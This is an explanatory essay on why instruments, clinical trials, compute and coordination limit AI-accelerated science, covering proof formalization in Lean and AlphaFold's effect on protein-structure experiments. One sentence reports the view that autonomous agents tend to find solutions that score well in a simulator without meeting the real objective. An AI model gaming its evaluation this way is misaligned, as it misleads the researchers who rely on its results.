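# Experiments, instruments, cohorts and clinical trials as limits on AI-driven scientific discovery

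## What can be copied in research and what cannot

Scientific research combines desk work with physical work. The desk work includes reading the literature, forming hypotheses, designing experiments and analysing the results. The physical work needs an X-ray source, a telescope, a blood sample, or a patient who agrees to try a new drug. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made much of the desk work fast and cheap, but it is still unclear how much this will speed up discovery as a whole. The answer varies widely between fields. A computer can fully check a mathematical proof, whereas a new drug usually needs years of human trials to show whether it works.

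A hypothesis is easy to copy. A group that suspects a certain compound slows a disease can send the idea to every laboratory in the world in an afternoon and still have it. But testing the compound requires instruments and patients. An hour of instrument time used for one compound can't be used for another, and a patient who joins one drug trial usually cannot join a second at the same time. Software that produces a thousand times as many hypotheses does not by itself provide any more instrument hours or patients.

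### Rival and nonrival inputs

Growth economists describe this difference with terms that Paul Romer borrowed from public finance in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). A good is *rival* if one person or firm using it prevents another from using it, and *nonrival* if one person's use in no way limits anyone else's. It is *excludable* if the owner can prevent others from using it. Rivalry depends only on the technology, while excludability also depends on the law. For example, a computer program is nonrival, but copyright or encryption can make it excludable.

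Romer's standard case of a nonrival input is a design for a new product, which he contrasts with the ability to add. A person who can add is in one place at a time and can solve only so many problems at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A second copy of a design costs next to nothing. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on a new disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers who turn out 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000 it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can go on using the same design. In symbols, let A stand for the nonrival inputs, X for the rival ones and F for output. Then for any multiple λ,

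F(A, λX) = λF(A, X).

Doubling the rival inputs alone doubles output, and if the nonrival inputs are productive too, doubling both more than doubles it. The equation does not determine what happens when the nonrival inputs, A, grow and the rival inputs, X, stay fixed. AI creates roughly this situation in an experimental science, where there are many more ideas but the same laboratories.

Romer's knowledge-driven model of research leaves out physical capital. The number of new designs per year equals δ × H × A, where H is the skilled labour in research, A is the stock of existing designs and δ is a productivity constant. Romer called leaving out capital an extreme simplification, made mainly to keep the algebra soluble. Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1990), in *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, added a "lab equipment" version. In this version, research uses skilled people, unskilled labour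 and capital goods such as oscilloscopes in the same proportions as manufacturing does, and knowledge of earlier designs contributes nothing. They regarded neither version as a complete description of research. Mathematics looks more like the knowledge-driven version and particle physics more like the lab equipment version, so a given improvement in AI should help mathematics more.

In Romer's terms, a measurement is rival while the instrument is in use and nonrival once the data exist. The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) in Grenoble, France, is a ring in which fast electrons give off intense X-rays, and visiting teams apply to use them. According to ESRF's *Highlights 2023*, teams asked for 27,456 eight-hour shifts in 2023 and the facility allocated 14,223, or about 52%. Under the ESRF data policy, a team has sole access to its data for three years and can ask to renew that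 period. The data are nonrival but excludable during this embargo, after which the facility opens data from publicly funded research to everyone.

Any number of AI systems can analyze the same old data at once. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, that AI could avoid only some new experiments by forming and checking its hypotheses on stored records. Records such as hospital files reflect what happened under past conditions, and by themselves they establish only correlations. To learn whether a treatment causes a recovery, researchers generally have to intervene and observe the result, or accept assumptions that the records cannot confirm. The paper still recommends mining old data to discard weak hypotheses before anyone pays to test them.

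### Capacity, duration and what nobody can manufacture

Rival inputs hold research back in several ways, and a remedy for one may be useless against another.

A *capacity limit* restricts how many experiments can run at once, and can be raised with money and construction. For example, the Advanced Light Source, an X-ray facility at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, granted 51% of the beam time requested for January to July 2026, according to its *General User Proposal Score Statistics*. It granted 94% on one infrared beamline (a station that delivers the light to a sample) and 23% on the most crowded beamline. The shortage is therefore at particular instruments, and a second copy of a crowded beamline would relieve it.

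The Republic of Science newsletter essay *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* describes shared facilities as club goods, which many institutions would use but would find uneconomical to build alone. It argues that as hypotheses become easier to produce, paying for instruments becomes a better use of public money relative to paying for ideas. A funder who buys a beamline also doesn't have to guess which hypothesis is right.

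A *duration limit* comes from the time a single experiment takes, which running more copies in parallel does not shorten. In 1879 the botanist William Beal buried twenty bottles of seeds in Michigan to find out how long seeds survive in soil. The Beal Botanical Garden's *Beal Seed Experiment* records that his successors lengthened the interval between openings from five years to ten and then to twenty, and dug up the sixteenth bottle in 2021. Four remain in the ground, and MSUToday, Michigan State University's news site, gives 2100 as the end date. Someone with unlimited funds could bury a million bottles tomorrow, but their seeds would not reach 142 years in the soil until 2168.

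Some things that researchers study cannot be made at any price, such as core-collapse supernovae, the explosions that end the lives of massive stars. *Search for Galactic core-collapse supernovae in a decade of data* (2023) quotes an estimated rate of 1.63 ± 0.46 per century in the Milky Way, or about one every sixty years. The closest in centuries, according to the review *Neutrinos from core-collapse supernovae* (2025), appeared on 23 February 1987 in a small neighbouring galaxy. Astronomers can only build better detectors and keep them running until the next one. Researchers also cannot increase the number of patients with a rare disease, or the amount of blood in a sample that a clinic froze twenty years ago.

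A single drug trial can be subject to all of these limits. It needs clinics and staff, it has to follow people for as long as the disease takes to progress, and it can recruit only willing people who have the disease. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI might make recruitment harder. If AI gets good at designing treatments for narrow groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from and will take longer to enroll enough of them for a statistically reliable result.

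### The falling price of reasoning

The supply of desk work, meanwhile, is growing very fast. The research group Epoch AI tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score on standard tests of AI models with the cheapest model that can do it. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this cost falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five tests of mathematics, science and games. One of the five is GPQA Diamond, a doctorate-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, more than 700 times cheaper.

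The cost of a given test score falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it and by 32% a quarter two years later. Other estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures from about threefold a year on one mathematics competition to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. Test scores are also an imperfect measure of useful scientific work, since developers can train models to do well on well-known tests. These declines apply only to a fixed level of ability. The cost of training the most advanced language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to separate Epoch AI research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. The downward trend for a fixed level of ability is nonetheless clear, and a laboratory content with last year's quality of reasoning can now buy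 far more of it for the same money.

Epoch AI compared the trend with four older technologies, including one laboratory measurement, DNA sequencing. The price of sequencing fell 1.84-fold a year between 2001 and 2025, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese article on the full study. So measurements can get much cheaper too, and a better machine may overcome a capacity limit that looks permanent. But even sequencing, one of the great successes in this respect, fell in price far more slowly. Three years at 13-fold a year cut a price to less than a two-thousandth, while three years at 1.84-fold cut it to about a sixth.

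### The scarcity inversion

If one input to research becomes plentiful, the inputs that remain scarce start to limit how fast research can proceed. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls this change *scarcity inversion*. The paper assumes that AI has become better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that needs only a computer, and leaves aside whether or when that will happen. Institutions now ration expert time. Under this assumption, they would have to ration four other things: the selection of questions worth pursuing, physical access to experiments and observations, validation (working out which claims the evidence supports), and decisions an institution must be accountable for, such as whether a risk is acceptable.

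DeBardeleben illustrates the argument with an imaginary search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. Teams of AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations cut the list to forty. The programme picks six to synthesise, and the instrument schedule has room for two. Someone then has to check the measurements against calibration and processing records before declaring a success. If the agents had proposed a hundred thousand compositions, the instrument would still have measured only two, so any gain from the extra reasoning would have to come from choosing two better candidates.

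The paper raises a serious objection to its own thesis. Selection and validation are largely reasoning, and if capable agents ought to make them easier too, it is unclear why they would become the scarce part. DeBardeleben answers that a limit remains wherever a task depends on something inference cannot supply. No model, however capable, has access to a measurement that nobody has made, and authority and public legitimacy have to come from an institution.

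This answer is convincing for physical access and institutional responsibility. It is much weaker for selection, where the objection seems mostly right, because choosing two compositions out of ten thousand takes judgement, and better models should get better at it. Validation falls in between, because part of it is checking arguments and part requires new measurements. It may also matter that the argument makes institutions like Los Alamos look important, since they own rare instruments and protected data, although DeBardeleben concedes that a national laboratory has little advantage in problems that a computer can settle from public information.

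A model may be able to predict a measurement so well that nobody needs to make it. DeBardeleben accepts that a validated simulation can rule out many candidates, but adds that researchers know where to trust it only because they have compared it with measurements. Tomašev and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that simulations are often crude and that autonomous agents are particularly good at finding solutions that score well in the simulator without meeting the real objective. They would use simulations to filter candidates and keep the experiment as the final test. How often a prediction can safely replace an experiment probably varies by field, and no general argument will settle it.

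Scarcity also motivates people to end it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that by 2030 the physical parts of research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts. It also predicts strong incentives and additional resources for overcoming the bottlenecks.

### A twelve-year project

If a project takes 3 years of desk work and 9 years of experiments and trials, with no overlap, AI that made the desk work instant would cut the total from 12 years to 9, a speed-up of one third. Making desk work just ten times faster would achieve most of that gain, cutting the total to 9.3 years. Formal models of bottlenecks refine this calculation, but even the rough result is far below the tenfold acceleration of biology that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has forecast.

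The calculation assumes that the 9 years are fixed, but AI may be able to reduce them. A project often spends years on experiments that turn out to be uninformative. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments limit the pace of research, AI can improve the design of the next experiment by comparing earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale that no individual could match. If four well-chosen experiments can provide as much information as six, the project gets shorter even though each experiment takes as long as before.

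The larger omission is failure. The sum follows one project to its end, whether or not it succeeds, and most candidate drugs, for instance, fail. Suppose a research programme can test ten projects at a time, each test takes 9 years, and one project in ten works. The programme then averages one success every 9 years. If projects are already queuing for the ten places, instant desk work lengthens the queue without adding successes. But if AI picks better projects and the hit rate (the share of tested candidates that pass) rises to one in five, the same ten places yield two successes. Better selection could increase successes at most tenfold here, if every project worked, and at most twofold in a field where half of all projects already succeed.

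Much therefore depends on whether AI can tell good ideas from bad ones before they are tested. Tomašev and colleagues expect methods that do this to be highly valuable. DeBardeleben cites a 2026 benchmark for ranking scientific hypotheses, on which a method based on the model's own confidence did better than asking a language model to judge, but was still far from reliable. The benchmark also used hypotheses that researchers had already published.

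## Mathematics and AI research: fields whose tests run on computers

Mathematics is a useful comparison because it has no physical test. A proof settles a mathematical claim, and computers can now write and check proofs, so nobody has to wait for a beamline or recruit patients. DeBardeleben observes that when a computer both generates and tests candidates, the result of one attempt can feed directly into the next. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, worked this way, with a language model rewriting programs and an automatic test scoring each version. It found a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

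### How a computer checks a proof

Journals ask other mathematicians to check proofs, but a proof can be too long for them to verify. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes how Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. His proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. Referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on it but could not certify all of it, so Hales began looking for a way to have a computer check it.

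Programs called proof assistants check a mathematical proof by treating it as a computer program. In Lean, which began at Microsoft Research in 2013, each mathematical statement corresponds to a *type*, which describes a kind of data, and a proof of the statement is a program that produces data of that type. For example, one can prove that a number is even by supplying the whole number that is half of it. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even is therefore a program that takes two numbers a and b with their halves m and n, and returns m + n as the half of a + b, along with the algebra showing that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A small part of Lean called the *kernel* then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic.

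The kernel is software, so it could contain bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have therefore written versions of it in several languages, because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

The slow part used to be formalization, the translation of an ordinary proof into code that Lean can check. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had reduced the effort of generating ideas almost to zero and that verifying them was now the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. By the autumn much of the verification had become faster too. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's AI agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in early September, producing some 13 million lines of code, and that by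 9 November they could do the same job in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process.

For mathematics, then, DeBardeleben's own objection to the scarcity inversion, that better reasoning should make validation cheaper too, looks right.

### The pace in 2026

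If an airline allows each airport at most three direct routes and wants every pair of airports to be at most two flights apart, the largest network it can build has ten airports. The *degree–diameter problem* is to find the largest network for any given limits on routes per airport (the degree) and flights between airports (the diameter). For most combinations of limits, mathematicians know only the largest network found so far. Finding a larger one is hard, but a computer can check a proposed network exactly.

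A community-maintained table lists the records for 126 combinations. DeBardeleben counted 192 record replacements from the start of 2026 to 7 October, across 80 of the combinations. The burst coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted search, but DeBardeleben warns that the table's history is incomplete and that the timing does not establish AI as the cause.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, after posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. An average result took as much computing as about three hours of OpenAI's public ChatGPT Pro service, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about the same, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between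 $400,000 and $4 million.

The model failed on about nine problems in ten, but its low success rate did little harm because the 3,600 failures used only computing time. In an experimental science, each failure would have required instrument time, materials or patients.

The best-known result of the year was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero and, through them, how regularly prime numbers occur. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of its model Claude tried to prove the hypothesis in August and failed, but improved a lower bound on the fraction of zeros that behave as the hypothesis requires. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just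 solved math’s most famous problem*. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day, after running it through several independent checkers.

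### Expert attention

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but someone still has to confirm that this statement is the one mathematicians care about. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a standard version and two independent tools confirmed the match. It took more work for a result on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved that the theory exists in the strict mathematical sense, and a committee of five physicists then checked whether about a million lines of code corresponded to the problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, but "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

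The written proof can also differ from the code. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen believes the code contains a valid solution, but a mathematician who studies the paper to understand the certified proof may be studying a different argument.

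Many results in the October release came without a complete Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 problems that had one, about a third. Leech and colleagues, writing four days after the release, put the share at 42%. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

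Understanding a proof takes far longer than checking it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano, a Brown University mathematician who uses AI in research, said of the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much." IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands that proof. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler, perhaps very soon, according to a note reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

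The mathematician Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that an impenetrable solution is barely progress. Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. Even if the proof is valid, other mathematicians have been unable to follow it, and it has had little of the influence such a result should have. Cohn argues that readers have to rework a proof's ideas themselves to absorb them, and that current AI models make this harder by producing messy, poorly motivated arguments full of needless calculation.

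An hour of a specialist's attention is a rival input, like an hour of beam time, but it is a softer limit because clearer writing would let specialists learn more in each hour, and AI models may well get better at writing. The models can also build on a result without waiting for people. Four other papers in the October release cite a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis from the same release, and a proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two more of the release's papers. Theorems can therefore accumulate much faster than mathematicians learn from them. How much this matters depends on what mathematics is for, and Cohn argues that without understanding, people cannot even tell which answers they need.

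### Computing hardware as a rival input

AI research also runs on computers, but its experiments take much more computation than checking a proof. A typical experiment trains a model with some change, such as a new way of selecting the training data, and measures whether the model improves. Researchers can't replace the training run with a checker, because they want to know how the trained model will perform.

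In these fields, different uses compete for the same computing hardware, or *compute*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes several uses that could each become a bottleneck: experiments, training new models, and *inference*, which means running existing models. AI agents that do research need inference, so an AI laboratory with a fixed stock of chips may have to give up some experiments to run more agents. A biologist using AI to design experiments hardly faces this trade-off.

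More chips would ease the shortage, so this is a capacity limit. But suppose the stock of chips stays fixed while AI supplies far more research labour. How much faster would AI research go? The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which economists write as σ. A common formula for research output R, with L for labour and K for compute, is

R = [½L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

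The equal weights of one half are only for illustration. The formula is undefined at σ = 0, where output equals the smaller input. Starting from one unit of each input and holding compute fixed, we get the following multiples of the original output.

| σ | 4 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 30 | No limit |

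When σ is below one, the amount of compute limits how much extra labour can achieve, but when σ is above one, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they describe as the first empirical estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, for leading AI laboratories. In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so research could keep accelerating on existing hardware. Their alternative model, however, allows for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models. It gives a σ of about zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute.

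The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be to be useful. Suppose a laboratory's compute grows tenfold, and so does the compute needed to train its best model. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, the laboratory can run ten times as many experiments as before. If useful experiments have to be as large as the best model, it can run no more than before. The truth is probably somewhere in between and depends on the research question, since some findings from small models hold for large ones and others do not. AI could itself make small experiments more useful by getting better at predicting the results of large training runs from them.

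Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on research compute and wages are limited, and they plan randomized trials to measure the elasticity more directly. Until such results exist, I would not put much weight on either estimate.

Theoretical work in 2026 has not removed the uncertainty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites their paper for the possibility that a shortage of experiment compute holds back progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also cites it, but leaves experiment compute out of its model. The model assumes an elasticity below one between different research tasks, and is used to study when AI labour can replace human labour. Its results therefore cannot show whether either kind of labour can replace experiments.

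OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday (DeBardeleben). If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, total research labour would have roughly quadrupled. In the table above, quadrupling labour multiplies output by between 1 and 2.3, depending on σ. An agent's day may be worth much less than a person's, or more on some tasks.

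OpenAI also reported faster code contributions and a record number of experiments per active experimenter. DeBardeleben notes that the figures are preliminary and that growth in compute may explain part of the rise in experiments. Many of the experiments may also teach researchers little.

### Limits on working in parallel

A laboratory with plenty of chips could still have trouble using a million AI researchers at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, so two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. Extra researchers help only if they can divide a problem into different tasks, work on them at the same time and combine the results.

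Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, identifies two obstacles. One is *serial depth*, the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Each step of a training run adjusts the model that the previous step produced, so the steps can't run at the same time. The same is true of experiments when the result of one determines what to try next. If each experiment takes two weeks, a laboratory can run at most 26 of them in a row in a year, however many chips it owns. More chips allow more sequences of experiments to run in parallel, but shortening each sequence requires a technical advance such as a faster chip. Serial depth is thus a duration limit, but engineers have more hope of reducing it than botanists have of speeding up an experiment on buried seeds.

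The other obstacle is coordination. Researchers need to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and settle on promising directions. Copies of an AI model have some advantages here, because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies also tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

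OpenAI's October release suited parallel work unusually well, because agents could tackle thousands of mostly separate problems without waiting for one another. Improving a single AI model is probably harder to divide up this way, since many changes interact and researchers have to test them together.

Trammell calls the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at once *parallelization technology*. At any moment, the effective amount of research is the smaller of two quantities: the research inputs available and the amount that current parallelization technology can put to use. Most models of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI at an ever-increasing rate, include only the first quantity. Adding the second gives three cases:

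1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual prediction of an explosion stands.
2. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

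Trammell does not estimate which case applies, and says that researchers have barely studied the question. AI could also speed up research without extra parallel work, for example if each artificial researcher gets better at choosing experiments. But the argument weakens a common inference from past data. If AI algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs behind them, the usual models predict an explosion once AI takes over the research. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit when those data were produced, so they may be a poor guide to a period with far too many researchers to coordinate.

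Trammell proposes an experiment to measure the limit. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined task and compare their progress over a fixed period. The task could be training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. At some group size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much larger a group could grow before this happened. The fixed period matters because progress also slows as the easy improvements run out, and in a longer test researchers could mistake that slowdown for an effect of crowding.

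## Protein structures: what happened to experiments after AlphaFold

Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules, is probably the best field for seeing whether accurate predictions make experiments unnecessary. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, together with predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins. Until then, determining a single protein's shape usually took months or years of laboratory work. Biologists continued to do these experiments after 2021, and several teams have tried to measure how AlphaFold2 changed that work.

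### How an experiment finds a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, its *structure*, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, and public databases hold these sequences for hundreds of millions of proteins, but structures are much harder to determine.

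Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, describe a long series of steps with many dropouts along the way. A team first clones the gene for the protein, copying it into a form that other cells can use. It then *expresses* the protein, which means getting those cells to make it, and purifies the result. After that it has a choice of three main methods:

- In *X-ray crystallography*, the team grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays through it and works backwards from the pattern of scattered rays. This gives the finest detail, but many proteins do not form good crystals.
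- In *cryo-electron microscopy* (cryo-EM), the team freezes many copies of the protein in a thin film of ice and combines hundreds of thousands of microscope images into a three-dimensional map. It suits large proteins, but the microscopes cost millions of dollars.
- In *nuclear magnetic resonance* (NMR) spectroscopy, the team puts dissolved protein in a strong magnetic field and uses radio pulses to work out distances between atoms. This is practical only for fairly small proteins.

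Determining one protein structure experimentally costs roughly $100,000 to $300,000. The Protein Structure Initiative, which ran from 2000 to 2017, tried to do this on an industrial scale and spent about $66,000 to $138,000 per structure, but fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected led to a published structure. A laboratory may spend months on a protein that never crystallises.

Teams deposit finished structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free public archive started in the early 1970s. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, put the number of unique protein structures at about 130,000, less than 0.1% of known proteins. At $100,000 each, the laboratory work cost about $13 billion.

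### A prediction trained on old experiments

AlphaFold2 learned from structures released in this archive before 30 April 2018. It also trained on its own most confident predictions for proteins whose structures nobody had solved. To predict a new structure, it compares the protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one often requires a matching change in the other. Many such pairs together narrow down the possible shapes.

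Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested prediction programs on protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100, and the organisers treat a prediction that scores about 90 as equal to an experimental result. Through 2016, winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

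DeepMind put about 365,000 predicted structures online in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later. Each prediction comes with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for every amino acid. Biologists generally trust the path of the chain where the score is above 70, though not always the finer details.

### Molecular replacement

Predictions can also make an experiment easier. The clearest case is *molecular replacement*, a method for turning X-ray data into a structure. It works as follows:

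1. The team measures how a crystal scatters X-rays, usually at a facility like the ESRF. The detector records how strong each scattered wave is but not its *phase*, meaning where its peaks fall relative to those of the other waves. The team needs both to reconstruct the protein.
2. It picks a known structure that should resemble the unknown one. Software tries this stand-in at different angles and positions in the crystal, and keeps the placement whose calculated scattering best fits the measurements.
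3. The software calculates phases from the stand-in and combines them with the measured strengths. This gives a rough map of where the protein's electrons are.
4. The team corrects the stand-in wherever it disagrees with the map, recalculates the phases, and repeats until the model fits the data.

Before AlphaFold2, the stand-in had to come from an earlier experiment and, as a rule of thumb, share at least 30% of its sequence with the protein being solved. Without such a relative, crystallographers usually had to get the phases from extra measurements, for example on crystals with heavy atoms added. A prediction can now serve as the stand-in for almost any protein, which can save crystals and beam time as well as desk work.

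Hill and Stein examined 46,570 X-ray structures. Before AlphaFold2, teams used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points more often for proteins with a solved relative than for proteins without one. By early 2024 the gap was below 10 points. Of the teams that used the method on a protein without a solved relative and named their starting model, more than half had started from an AlphaFold prediction. The gap began to close only after AlphaFold2's release, so AlphaFold2 is very likely the cause.

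Newer software does more with the same data. *CrystalBoltz* (2026), for instance, presents an AI method for turning X-ray measurements into a finished structure. But these tools help mainly at the end of the process, and a team still has to make the protein, purify it and grow the crystal.

### Did the number of experiments change?

Hill and Stein found that the rate of deposits in the PDB hardly changed after AlphaFold's release in July 2021, and may have risen slightly. It should have fallen if predictions had replaced experiments. They counted 61,638 structures deposited between January 2017 and March 2024, leaving out near-identical batches and proteins of the Covid-19 virus. Laboratories were not just finishing old projects, since more than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release.

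Experimenters also did not move in large numbers to proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly. AlphaFold2's average confidence score for the proteins they solved fell by only about one point. Hill and Stein note that Jerry Qian, in a 2026 working paper, found that within narrow classes of proteins, experimenters moved more clearly away from the best-predicted ones.

Two other studies report large increases. Mohnen and Gans followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025 and compared how deposits changed for proteins with more and less *coverage*, the share of a protein's amino acids that AlphaFold2 predicts with a confidence of at least 70. After 2021, deposits for a fully covered protein rose by 41% relative to a protein with no coverage. Follow-up deposits, which are further structures of proteins already in the archive, rose by 64%. However, very few proteins have no coverage, and the average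 is 87%. Between the best-covered and worst-covered quarters of proteins, the differences were 14% for deposits and 21% for follow-up deposits.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, matched researchers whose work builds on AlphaFold2, judging by citations, with similar structural biologists whose work does not, and compared how each group's output changed. Users deposited 45% more structures, and laboratories that used it deposited 27% more. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab, which published it, says it kept full control of the methods and the report.

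These increases can occur even if the total number of structures stays flat. Suppose laboratories deposit 100 structures of well-predicted proteins and 100 of badly predicted ones each year, then 117 and 83 after AlphaFold2. The total is still 200, but the well-predicted group has gained 41% relative to the other. Mohnen and Gans's method removes any change that affects all proteins equally in a given year, so it cannot measure changes in the total. Together with Hill and Stein's count, their result looks more like a change in which proteins laboratories work on than the increase in experimental activity they describe.

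The comparison of users has a different problem, because a team that solves a structure with an AlphaFold prediction will normally cite AlphaFold2 in the paper that reports it. Citing AlphaFold2 and depositing a structure therefore go together, even if the team would have solved the structure without the prediction. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found no comparable rise among users of most other new methods, which is evidence against the idea that productive researchers adopt every new tool but doesn't rule out the link between citing and depositing. They also acknowledge that the laboratories using AlphaFold2 still differed from the others after matching.

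Hill and Stein's count is the most direct evidence on the total, and it shows neither a collapse nor a boom. But nobody knows how many structures laboratories would have solved without AlphaFold2, and a simple count treats easy and hard structures alike. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that structures from papers citing AlphaFold2 tended to rest on poorer raw data, but that the finished models were as accurate as others built from equally good data. Teams may therefore be using AlphaFold2 on more difficult proteins, in which case the same number of structures represents more progress than before. Still, predictions have been free since 2021 and output has not risen sharply, as one would expect if it is limited by protein samples, instruments and skilled staff.

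### New proteins or familiar ones?

The studies disagree more seriously about whether experimenters now explore more widely. Sun and colleagues analysed 245,396 PDB entries and grouped proteins that share about 70% of their sequence into clusters. They called a structure novel if nobody had deposited one from the same cluster more than a year earlier. Before AlphaFold2, the novel share was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The fall then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued. The change occurred almost entirely among proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts confidently.

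Mohnen and Gans found that well-predicted proteins with no experimental structure did not become more likely to get their first one after AlphaFold2. They estimate a 31% fall, but treat it cautiously because part of the decline began before AlphaFold2. The first structures that laboratories produced were more often of proteins with a close relative already in the archive.

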